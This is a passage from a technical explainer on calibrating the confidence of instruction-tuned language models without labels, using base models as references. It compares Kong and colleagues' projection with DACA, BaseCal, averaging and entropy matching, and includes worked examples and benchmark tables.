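The projection is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem. It has one unknown for each option in each pair of reports that occurs, so at most 6,124 unknowns for MMLU and 48,705 for CommonsenseQA. Kong and colleagues solve it with the open-source solver Clarabel through CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation. At the default step, each solve took between 0.10 and 5.51 seconds on an ordinary processor. Running the language models took about six hours on one graphics card, so collecting the reports takes up almost all of the computing time.

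Four of the nine main runs ended with the status "optimal" and five with "optimal_inaccurate", which means that the solver missed its strict accuracy targets but met looser ones. According to Clarabel's documentation, the default targets for the gap from the optimum are 10⁻⁸ (strict) and 5 × 10⁻⁵ (looser).

An error of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the average loss is harmless, but the map could still have a large error. A primary report that occurs once among 1,531 questions has so little weight that its repaired confidence could be off by 28 percentage points within the looser target. This is a worst case, and the actual errors may be far smaller. CVXR's *Solver Peculiarities*, a guide for a related package, shows the same status appearing when a different problem is solved on a finer grid, and the software's warning suggests trying another solver or other settings. Solving the problem again in this way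 is a quick check here too, because two accurate solutions should give almost the same map.

To apply the map to a new question, we get the primary's answer and confidence in the same two steps, round the confidence to the same grid, and look up the report in the map.

Kong and colleagues leave a report unchanged if it never occurred in the sample, because the map has no entry for it. For example, an unseen "B, 63%" stays at 63%, even if the map turns "B, 62%" into "B, 48%". At the default step, unseen reports made up at most 4–6% of the test cases on MMLU-Redux and under 1% on CommonsenseQA.

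### How a fine grid can harm a calibrated model

Rounding to a finer grid loses less information. But if the grid is too fine, each report occurs only once or twice, and the equations become a stronger condition than calibration.

The disagreement example shows this. Both predictors report 20% or 80%, each half the time, and they now disagree on 30% of all cases. They are mutually calibrated, so the correct repair is to change nothing. Now suppose the reference's reports vary slightly, to values such as 19.98% or 20.03%, and the grid is fine enough to keep them all distinct. Kong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the result follows from their equations.

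Each reference report now occurs in a single case. Calibration should mean that the event happens in about 20% of all the cases where the reference reports about 20%. The equations instead require a probability of about 20% in each of these cases separately, whatever the primary reports there. The reference-compatible set shrinks to a single point, and the map replaces each primary report with the average of the reference's reports in the same cases:

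0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.38

So the map turns 20% into 38% and, by symmetry, 80% into 62%. If the primary was calibrated, this raises its Brier score by 0.18² = 0.0324. The program would instead output a guaranteed fall of 0.0324, because it calculates the fall as the squared distance between the old and new reports.

The problem shrinks as more cases share each reference report. Let every distinct report occur in k cases, and let the primary disagree in j of them. The counting argument from the test for contradictions still works, but the lowest possible frequency behind the primary's 20% reports is now the average of |j/k − 0.2| over all the groups, instead of |0.3 − 0.2| = 0.1. With many groups and random disagreements, we get:

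| Cases per reference report | The map turns 20% into | Rise in Brier score if the primary was calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.0324 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.0092 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.0014 |
| 4 or more | 20% | 0 |

Four cases per report are enough here only because the predictors are far from contradicting each other. If they disagreed on 40% of cases, the most that mutual calibration allows, the map would turn 20% into 25% with four cases per report and into 21% with ten. In this example, sampling error always makes the predictors look more contradictory than they are.

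With three or more options, answer-and-confidence reports constrain each case less than full distributions do. Suppose the reference reports "A, 60%" in a single case. If the primary also chose A, the equations fix the probability of its answer at 60%. If the primary chose B, they only limit B's probability to between 0% and 40%.

The map can still collapse towards the reference. Suppose the primary reports "B, 90%" on ten questions. The reference reports "B, 70%" on eight of them and "A, 60%" on the other two, with small variations that make all ten of its reports distinct. The equations then limit B's frequency to (8 · 0.7 + 2 · 0.4)/10 = 64%, so the map turns 90% into 64%, even if B is right on nine of the ten questions.

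### What happened on different grids

Kong and colleagues repeated their experiments with six grid steps. These are the resulting ECEs on two of the three benchmarks, where R stands for MMLU-Redux and C for CommonsenseQA:

| Grid step | Qwen3, R | Llama 3.1, R | Ministral 3, R | Qwen3, C | Llama 3.1, C | Ministral 3, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.127 | 0.253 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.210 | 0.169 |
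| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.202 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.115 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.186 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.115 | 0.067 |
| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.093 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.085 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.014 |

The approximate 95% margins of error are 0.01 on MMLU-Redux and 0.02 on CommonsenseQA. Every step lowers ECE compared with no repair, and Kong and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of grid.

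The choice of grid step greatly affects how well the repair works. On MMLU-Redux, the ECE of Qwen3 and Ministral 3 is lowest with a step of 0.01 and rises on finer grids. On CommonsenseQA, the finest grid is best for all three models. Kong and colleagues point out that CommonsenseQA has over six times as many unlabelled questions, which provide more observations for a fine grid. On the original MMLU, which uses the same small unlabelled sample as MMLU-Redux, the best step is 0.01 for Qwen3, 0.005 for Ministral 3 and 0.002 for Llama 3.1.

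Collapse towards the reference could also produce this pattern. As the grid gets finer, the map would pull the primary's confidences down towards the base model's probabilities for the same answers. For an overconfident primary, this lowers ECE at first, then raises it once the confidences become too low. At a step of 0.002, each model has about 1,500 possible reports on a four-option benchmark, nearly as many as there are questions in the MMLU sample. Llama's low ECE of 0.051 at that step may therefore come partly from sampling error that happened to push its confidences in the right direction.

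The published comparison of grids gives only ECE, which doesn't distinguish confidences that are too high from those that are too low. Brier scores for each step would help show whether the finer maps had lost useful distinctions between cases.

Kong and colleagues give no finite-sample guarantee. They suggest using the finest grid on which the joint distribution of reports remains "sufficiently populated", but they don't say how many cases that requires. Someone without labels can't choose the grid step from a table like the one above, because computing ECE requires them.

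### Signs of trouble

The simplest check that needs no labels is to count how many cases share each reference report. If many reports occur only once or twice, the equations use frequencies estimated from one or two cases. To fix this, we can merge neighbouring reports and solve the program again. Merging 19.98% with 20.03% loses almost no information, so a correction that disappears after such a merge was probably sampling error.

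We can also test for collapse directly. For each primary report, we compute the average probability the base model gave to the primary's answer. If the map's confidences nearly match these averages, the repair has done little more than copy the base model.

Another warning sign is that the repair often changes the model's answers. The map treats all questions with the report "B, 55%" alike, so changing the answer to A implies that A is the most common correct answer among them. Option letters have no fixed meaning across questions, so this would be strange unless the primary has a strong bias toward certain letters. In the experiments, the repair changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every setting.

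The method doesn't guarantee a smooth map, so we should also compare neighbouring confidences. If "C, 81%" becomes 62% and "C, 82%" becomes 79%, the likely cause is that a few cases happened to fall on one side of the boundary. A real reversal, like the one in the disagreement example with m = 0.8, should persist after we merge neighbouring reports.

### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions suit this method because the same few reports recur. Thousands of questions can share the answer C, for example. With free-text answers, almost every report would be unique, so nearly every pair would contain a single case. The program also grows with the number of possible reports, and Kong and colleagues say that applying it directly to open-ended answers may be computationally infeasible.

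One way around this is to turn each question into the yes/no event that the primary's answer is correct. The primary reports its confidence in its answer and the base model reports a probability for the same answer, so each report is a single probability again.

But we must now assume that the reference, the base model, is calibrated on answers that another model chose, which doesn't follow from calibration on its own answers. Suppose that across all questions, answers to which the base model assigns a 30% probability are right 30% of the time. A more accurate primary will tend to choose such an answer when it is right and not when it is wrong. Well over 30% of the ones it chooses may therefore be right, and a repair that relied on the base model's probability would make the primary underconfident.

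## Simpler repairs that use a reference model

The projection needs enough cases for each pair of reports, and it changes nothing unless the two models contradict each other. Several simpler methods also use a base model as the reference for a post-trained one, but fit at most one parameter. They can correct overconfidence that the projection doesn't change, but they can also make a well-calibrated model worse.

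We can compare most of them on one example, in which every question has two options. The base model always has 70% confidence in its answer and is right 70% of the time, so it is calibrated. The post-trained model always has 95% confidence, and it chooses a different answer from the base model on 30% of questions. Suppose it is right 80% of the time:

| | Share of questions | Post-trained model is right | Base model's probability for that answer |
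|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70% | 86% | 70% |
| Different answers | 30% | 67% | 30% |

### One temperature, fitted where the models agree

Temperature scaling normally requires labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's probabilities instead. Let p(i) be the base model's probability for option i, and let q(i) be the post-trained model's probability after scaling with temperature τ. The obvious approach is to choose the τ that minimises the average over all unlabelled questions of

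sum over i of p(i) · ln(p(i)/q(i))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on the projection.

In our example, the best fit gives the post-trained model's answers the average probability that the base model gives them, which is 0.7 · 70% + 0.3 · 30% = 58%. This takes a temperature of about 9. But these answers are right 80% of the time, so the repair replaces 15 points of overconfidence with 22 points of underconfidence.

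The main problem arises when the models disagree. On those questions, the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of only 30%, although that answer is right 67% of the time. The base model is calibrated over all questions, but not over those where a more accurate model gives a different answer.

With two options, no temperature can lower the confidence in the preferred answer below 50%, so these questions push the fitted temperature towards infinity. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat only on questions where the models disagreed, the temperature kept rising and became very large.

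They also claim that, with k options, the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k. This is true for two options but can fail for three or more. Suppose the post-trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and the base model gives them 33%, 66% and 1%. The base model's probability for A is below a third, but the best temperature is about 1.02. A very high temperature would fit badly because it would raise C's probability to about 33%, while both models give it 1%.

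Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), leaves out every question where the models choose different answers. It fits a temperature by minimising the same divergence on the remaining questions, then applies that temperature to all questions.

In our example, the base model gives 70% to every answer the models share, so DACA lowers the post-trained model's confidence from 95% to 70%, with a temperature of about 3.5. This is 10 points too low, because agreement between the models is evidence that an answer is right, and the base model's confidence doesn't reflect that evidence. The Brier score still improves from 0.183 to 0.170, whereas fitting the temperature on all questions worsens it to 0.208.

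DACA uses the reference only to fit the temperature, so nobody needs to run the base model on new questions. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it needs little data.

A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between answers. If a model is overconfident when it answers A but not when it answers B, any temperature that fixes the overconfidence on A makes the model underconfident when it answers B. A single temperature also can't reproduce the repair in the investment example, where 10% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%, because a temperature that raises 10% towards 50% also lowers 70%.

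### How well DACA worked

Luo and colleagues tested DACA on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They fitted a separate temperature for each subject on its validation questions, of which there are about 27 on average. These are the resulting ECEs, averaged over subjects:

| Post-trained model | No repair | DACA | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
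| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did slightly better than labels for three of the four models. This can happen because 27 right-or-wrong outcomes give only a rough estimate of a temperature. The base model's probabilities can be less noisy, even if they are somewhat biased.

The remaining ECE of about 0.08 also overstates the miscalibration. Each subject has only about 250 test questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance.

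With one temperature for all of MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA reduced Llama 3 70B's ECE from 0.198 to 0.035, and using labels reduced it to 0.036. The results on MathQA, a benchmark of maths problems, were less consistent. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DACA reduced ECE from 0.152 to 0.075, while using labels reduced it to 0.030.

The reference doesn't have to be the model that the post-trained one came from. This is useful for commercial models whose base versions aren't public. Luo and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA with three small base models from other companies:

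| Reference | Reference's own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.044 | 0.070 |

GPT-4o's ECE without repair was 0.212. The better-calibrated references gave slightly better results, but all three removed most of the error.

They also tried two methods with more parameters. Vector scaling fits a separate factor for each option, and matrix scaling can also combine the scores of different options. In principle, both can correct errors that a single temperature can't. But for Llama 3 70B on MedMCQA, the two methods gave ECEs of 0.038 and 0.037, no better than the single temperature, so errors that differ between option letters may not have mattered much in this case.

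For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues asked both models whether the post-trained model's answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. DACA then works as it does for any question with two options. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, it reduced Qwen2.5 32B's ECE from 0.310 to 0.052. With the same 32B base model as reference, it reduced Qwen2.5 14B's ECE from 0.472 to 0.254, which still left that model badly calibrated.

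### Letting the base model score the answer

A more direct approach is to have the post-trained model write an answer and then ask the base model how probable that answer is. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, do this for free-text answers. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, its new confidence is

(1/n) · sum over t of P(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the base model's probability for each token, given the question and the tokens before it. They call this method BaseCal-ReEval. It fits nothing and needs no sample of unlabelled questions, but it runs the base model on every new answer.

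Unlike temperature scaling, this method can lower the confidence in one answer and raise it in another. But it assumes that the base model's average token probability matches how often the other model's answers are right, and there is no general reason why it should.

One reason is that an average of token probabilities isn't the probability of the answer. Suppose the base model gives "Marie" a probability of 40% and then gives "Curie" 98%. The probability of the full name is about 39%, but the average is 69%. The easy second token raises the confidence, although it provides little evidence about whether the answer is right. The problem doesn't arise for multiple-choice answers that are a single letter.

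Another reason, as the previous section explained, is that a calibrated base model may not be calibrated on answers that another model chose. In our two-option example, its probabilities for the post-trained model's answers have a Brier score of 0.21, which is worse than no repair. With two options, this score always equals the base model's own Brier score. If the base model gives A a probability of q, it gives B 1 − q, and the squared error is the same whichever of the two we score. The post-trained model's higher accuracy therefore doesn't improve the score.

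Tan and colleagues tested the method on the 7B or 8B instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2. Another language model judged whether the free-text answers were correct, and it disagreed with human judgements on 1 of 100 answers they checked. The table gives ECE averaged over the three models:

| Benchmark | No repair | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Temperature fitted on labels |
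|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.320 | 0.277 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.143 |

Scoring with the base model always helped, but on Natural Questions and SQuAD the ECE stayed above 0.25. Those confidences are still far from calibrated, and someone without labels wouldn't know it. On MMLU, scoring with the base model did better than the temperature fitted on labels, possibly because MMLU's labelled training questions aren't much like its test questions.

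BaseCal-ReEval can also be compared with DACA on MMLU, where Tan and colleagues fitted DACA on the same unlabelled questions. BaseCal-ReEval had a lower ECE and Brier score for all three models. For Qwen2.5, for example, its ECE was 0.039, compared with 0.070 for DACA.

BaseCal-Proj, the other method in the table, avoids running the whole base model on new answers. Just before a language model outputs token probabilities, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the final hidden state. An output layer turns this list into probabilities. Tan and colleagues learn a linear map

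h′ = W · h + b

which takes the post-trained model's hidden state h and predicts the one that the base model would have for the same text. They choose W and b to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual states. They then put h′ through the base model's output layer and average the token probabilities as before. (Although they call this map a projection, it has nothing to do with the projection onto the reference-compatible set.)

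Fitting the map took 10,000 unlabelled questions for most benchmarks, and 2,000 more to decide when to stop training. After that, the method needs only the output layer of the base model and a little extra computation. The table shows that this makes calibration slightly worse.

The map has to predict the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. Doubling the state doubles the scores that the output layer computes from it, which has about the same effect as halving the temperature. When Tan and colleagues matched only the direction, ECE on TriviaQA rose to between 0.50 and 0.61, much worse than with no repair.

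When they also trained the map on one free-text benchmark and tested it on another, its ECE was about the same as when they used one benchmark for both. A temperature fitted on labels did worse on new benchmarks, where its ECE rose by 0.089 on average. The right temperature depends on how hard the questions are, so labels from one benchmark can give the wrong temperature for another.

Tan and colleagues evaluated short factual answers and left long answers and complex reasoning for later work. There is some evidence that reasoning is a problem. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) studied nine reasoning models and found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but not when they reason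 first. Zollo and colleagues' own method learns from whether two answers by the same model agree, and doesn't use a base model.

### Averaging the two confidences

We can average the two models' probabilities for an answer instead of choosing between them. In our example, the post-trained model's answers then get 82.5% confidence when the models agree and 62.5% when they disagree. These are close to the true frequencies of 86% and 67%, and the Brier score falls to 0.154.

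Averages often do well under squared error. If B₁ and B₂ are the Brier scores of the two sets of confidences, the average has a score of

(B₁ + B₂)/2 − d/4

where d is the mean squared difference between the two confidences. The average therefore can't be worse than the worse of the two. It can be better than both if their scores are similar and they often differ, as in our example. But it can also be much worse than the better one, and without labels we don't know which one that is.

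Averaging two calibrated predictors can produce a miscalibrated one. In the first section's weather example, the forecaster who gave 100% or 0% and the one who always gave 50% were both calibrated. Averaging their forecasts gives 75% or 25%, the same forecasts as the miscalibrated forecaster in that section's table.

We assumed that the post-trained model was right on 80% of questions, but the unlabelled data don't tell us this. With two options, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. They disagree on 30% of questions, so the post-trained model's accuracy could be anything from 40% to 100%. The Brier scores for three possibilities are:

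| Post-trained model's accuracy | No repair | Temperature fitted on all questions | DACA | Base model's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.363 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.244 |
| 80% | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.154 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.184 | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.086 |

Every row has the same unlabelled data, so each method makes the same repair in all three. In the last row, the post-trained model was already calibrated, so all of these repairs harm it. The projection would leave the 95% reports unchanged, because the last row shows that both models could be calibrated. It would therefore do no harm in the last row, but it would not correct the overconfidence in the first two.

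Someone who uses DACA or an average assumes that the case in the last row is unlikely. This is often a reasonable assumption for language models, since post-training so often makes them overconfident. But it rests on experience with other models, and none of these methods has a worst-case guarantee like the projection's.

A fixed weight of one half may also be a poor choice. If the base model is much less accurate, it should probably get less weight, but finding the best weight requires labels.

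### Matching the average uncertainty

A temperature can also be chosen without comparing the models question by question. Sumit and colleagues match the average entropy of two models' predictions. The entropy of a prediction is

−(sum over i of q(i) · ln q(i))

Entropy is 0 when a model is certain and, with four options, 1.39 when it gives each option 25%. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal and raises the entropy, so a simple search can find the temperature that gives the required average entropy.

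They tested this in the self-training experiment described earlier. The reference is the starting model, corrected with a temperature of about 10.5 that was fitted on labels and reduced the model's ECE to 0.074. After each round of training, they chose a new temperature that made the model's average entropy on the unlabelled test questions equal to the reference's. So the method needs labels only once, at the start.

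They compared this with keeping the original temperature and with refitting it on labels every round. They also varied the training, for example by using a different loss or by mixing in the datasets' correct answers. These are some of the ECEs after five rounds:

| Model and training | Original temperature | Entropy matching | Temperature refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, own answers | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
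| 1.7B, own answers with focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half own and half correct answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, correct answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Entropy matching was within 0.010 of the temperature refitted on labels in every variant except label smoothing, which trains the model towards less extreme probabilities. There, entropy matching gave 0.102 and refitting on labels gave 0.081. Sumit and colleagues suggest that label smoothing changes the shape of the predictions in a way that a single temperature can't undo.

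In the first row, entropy matching made no difference because the original temperature still worked well. It helped most where training had made the model much less confident.

The method assumes that the model should be about as uncertain after training as it was before. That was reasonable in these runs because accuracy stayed close to its original 57%. If training had raised accuracy to 80%, matching the old entropy would have left the model underconfident.

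Matching a post-trained model to its less accurate base model would cause the same problem. In our two-option example, it would lower the 95% confidence to 70%, as DACA does. Entropy matching also doesn't account for which questions a model is uncertain about, so a model could be very confident on the questions where it should be uncertain and still have the right average entropy.

### Training the strong model on the weak one

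All these repairs leave both models' answers and parameters unchanged. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead trains the stronger model on the weaker model's outputs. The stronger model can end up better than the weaker one, and the explanation uses the same geometry as the projection.

Kong and colleagues cite several analyses of this gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) characterise it for squared loss. Xu and colleagues (2026) relate it to "misfit", the gap that remains between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training, which they measure with a Bregman divergence.

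We can see why misfit matters from the Pythagorean inequality. Let W be the weak teacher's predictions and T the true probabilities. Suppose the predictions that the student could learn form a convex set that contains T, and that training finds the point S of this set closest to W. Then, for squared distance,

D(T, S) ≤ D(T, W) − D(S, W)

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the misfit. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 75% in each of two equally common groups, and the teacher predicts 60% for one group and 80% for the other. If the student can't tell the groups apart, it learns to predict 70% for both. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.0125 and the student's is 0.0025, so the difference is 0.01, which equals the misfit.

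Kong and colleagues' method moves the primary's reports into a convex set defined by the reference's calibration. In weak-to-strong training, the weak model's predictions are moved instead, and the strong model's own limits define the set. If the strong model is flexible enough to copy the weak model perfectly, there is no misfit, so the inequality does not guarantee any gain. The strong model would also copy the weak model's miscalibration. Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the strong model's calibration to the weak model's and to how much the two disagree.

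The inequality holds even if the weak model is miscalibrated, but it assumes that the strong model could learn the true probabilities. Unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption either.

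## Measured results on multiple-choice benchmarks

Kong and colleagues compared the projection with several of the simpler repairs on multiple-choice questions. For the label-free methods, they used the known answers only to score the results.

### The set-up

The models are again Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, each with about 8 billion parameters. In each case, the base model is the reference and the instruction-tuned version is the primary. The test sets contain 14,042 questions for MMLU, 5,700 for MMLU-Redux and 1,221 for CommonsenseQA. Each method fitted its correction on the separate questions described earlier, and the supervised methods also used their labels.

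MMLU and MMLU-Redux share their fitting questions, so each model has one map for both benchmarks. The nine combinations of model and benchmark therefore test only six different maps.

These are the accuracies before any repair:

| Model | MMLU-Redux, base | MMLU-Redux, instruct | CommonsenseQA, base | CommonsenseQA, instruct | MMLU, base | MMLU, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 77.2% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 82.8% | 74.6% | 79.7% |
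| Llama 3.1 | 65.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 78.3% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Ministral 3 | 75.7% | 80.3% | 69.9% | 75.4% | 72.6% | 76.4% |

The other two measures are ECE, with ten equal-width bins, and the Brier score of the model's confidence in its chosen answer. The 95% margins of error for ECE are about 0.007 on MMLU, 0.01 on MMLU-Redux and 0.02 on CommonsenseQA. These margins reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the fact that another unlabelled sample would have produced a somewhat different map.

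### Calibration error

In this table, "average" means averaging the two models' confidences, and "temperature" means a single temperature fitted on labels:

| ECE | Base | Instruct | Projection | DACA | Average | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.036 |
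| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.111 |
| MMLU, Qwen3 | 0.027 | 0.149 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 | 0.009 | 0.261 | 0.143 | 0.036 | 0.102 | 0.039 |
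| MMLU, Ministral 3 | 0.056 | 0.208 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.033 |

The projection reduced the primary's ECE in all nine settings, by 45% to 87%. The temperature fitted on labels did better than the projection in six of them, though only by 0.002 for Qwen3 on MMLU. Compared with DACA, the projection was clearly worse for Llama, clearly better in four other settings, and close in the remaining two.

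For Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux, the projection beat the labelled temperature at only one of the six grid steps that Kong and colleagues tried. At the other five, its ECE was between 0.050 and 0.099, worse than the temperature's 0.043.

This result also depends on how we compute ECE. With five other ways of choosing the bins, the repaired model's ECE was between 0.057 and 0.071 instead of 0.035. The ten original bins are wide enough for errors in opposite directions to cancel. But the repaired model had a lower ECE than the unrepaired one under every binning scheme, in all nine settings. It also did better on SmoothECE, which uses smoothing instead of bins.

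### Brier scores

The Brier scores are less favourable to the projection:

| Brier score | Base | Instruct | Projection | DACA | Average | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.1 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.187 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 0.128 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.129 | 0.148 |
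| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.117 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.171 | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.210 | < 0.177 | 0.193 |
| MMLU, Qwen3 | 0.137 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 | 0.167 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.192 | 0.183 | 0.192 |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 | 0.138 | 0.214 | 0.176 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.169 |

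The projection lowered the primary's Brier score by 9% to 18%. But averaging did better in all nine settings, and DACA did better in seven, though only slightly in some. The labelled temperature also did better in seven settings and tied with the projection in another.

For Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux, the projection has a much lower ECE than DACA but about the same Brier score. A likely reason is that the projection's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones less well. A temperature keeps the primary's confidences in their original order, but the projection estimates a new value for each answer and confidence level separately, so sampling error can blur the distinctions the primary already makes.

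More flexible supervised methods can do better than a single temperature. Isotonic regression had a lower Brier score than the projection for all three models on both MMLU-Redux and CommonsenseQA, although the differences for Ministral were under 0.002. PAC-Bayes recalibration, which also uses labels, did worse than the projection for Llama on MMLU-Redux, with an ECE of 0.166 compared with 0.134.

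### Why averaging did so well

Kong and colleagues appear to average each model's confidence in its own answer, even when the answers differ. The average in the previous section instead used both models' probabilities for the same answer.

The method works well when the primary's accuracy is about halfway between the two models' mean confidences. Unrepaired Qwen3 has an ECE of 0.127 on MMLU-Redux whichever bins we use, which suggests that it is overconfident at all confidence levels. If so, its mean confidence is about 95%. The base model's mean confidence is within about 3 points of its accuracy of 77%, so the two confidences average about 86%, close to the primary's accuracy of 83%. For Llama, the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 81%, but the primary's accuracy is 71%, so averaging leaves it about 10 points overconfident.

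The base model's probability for the primary's answer was much less useful by itself. For Qwen3 on MMLU-Redux and Ministral on CommonsenseQA, it gave a worse Brier score than no repair (0.141 compared with 0.136, and 0.223 compared with 0.205).

Averaging requires running the base model on every new question, while the projection and DACA need it only for fitting. In these experiments the extra computation would be modest, because the base model processes the question and outputs one token, whereas the primary writes out its reasoning. Keeping a second 8-billion-parameter model in memory may be the larger burden. For someone who has enough memory and expects the primary to be overconfident, averaging looks like the better choice on these benchmarks.

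### Accuracy hardly changes

Accuracy changed little. The largest change was an apparent gain for Ministral on MMLU-Redux, from 80.30% to 80.48%. Kong and colleagues suggest the base model may have corrected some answers that the primary model got wrong with high confidence.

Judging by the paper's own figures, the gain probably comes from leaving out 13 of the 5,700 questions, each of which lacks a valid prediction from at least one of the compared methods. An accuracy of 80.30% on all 5,700 questions means 4,577 right answers, and 4,577 out of the remaining 5,687 is 80.48%. Leaving out one question likewise explains Ministral's apparent gain on CommonsenseQA, from 75.35% to 75.41%. A control with an uninformative reference, described below, also reached 80.48% and 75.41%, which would be a strange coincidence if the base model's knowledge had caused the gains.

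### Would the base model alone be enough?

We can't compare the two models fairly using the Brier scores in the table, because the models give different answers. A model that is usually wrong can have an excellent Brier score if it reports low confidence. The confidence loss allows a fairer comparison because it subtracts accuracy from the Brier score.

By that measure, the repaired primary beat the base model in eight of the nine settings. The exception was Qwen3 on CommonsenseQA, where the base model's loss was −0.715 and the repaired primary's was −0.697 (lower is better). The base model was also slightly more accurate there, so users would have done better to discard the primary.

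In three other settings, the repaired primary's advantage over the base model was less than 0.01: Llama on both MMLU benchmarks and Ministral on MMLU. It still gave more correct answers than the base model in all three, but its remaining miscalibration nearly offset this gain in accuracy. The clearest gains over the base model were on CommonsenseQA, at 0.063 for Llama and 0.072 for Ministral.

### A control with an uninformative reference

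A repair could lower ECE just by making an overconfident model less confident, without using any information from the reference. To test for this, Kong and colleagues replaced the base model with the uniform guess over shuffled options described earlier.

| Reduction in ECE | Uniform reference | Base model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.1 | 0.007 | 0.119 |
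| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 0.016 | 0.144 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.000 | 0.072 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.104 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 0.001 | 0.112 |

The uniform reference achieved less than a fifth of the base model's reduction in every row, and the results on MMLU were similar, so most of the improvement depends on the base model's reports.

The small gains that remain could arise by chance, even if the primary isn't biased toward certain letters. Suppose a model always has 95% confidence and, by chance, answers A on 27% of the fitting questions. Its probabilities then imply that A is correct on at least 25.7% of them, which contradicts the uniform reference's 25%. With 1,531 questions, the share of A answers has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance can easily produce such a contradiction.

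Some of the base model's larger reduction could still come from the problem with fine grids described in the section on running the repair. This control doesn't rule that out, because the uniform reference makes the same report for every question and so never produces the thinly populated cells that can pull the primary's confidences towards the base model's.

### Why the projection left Llama overconfident

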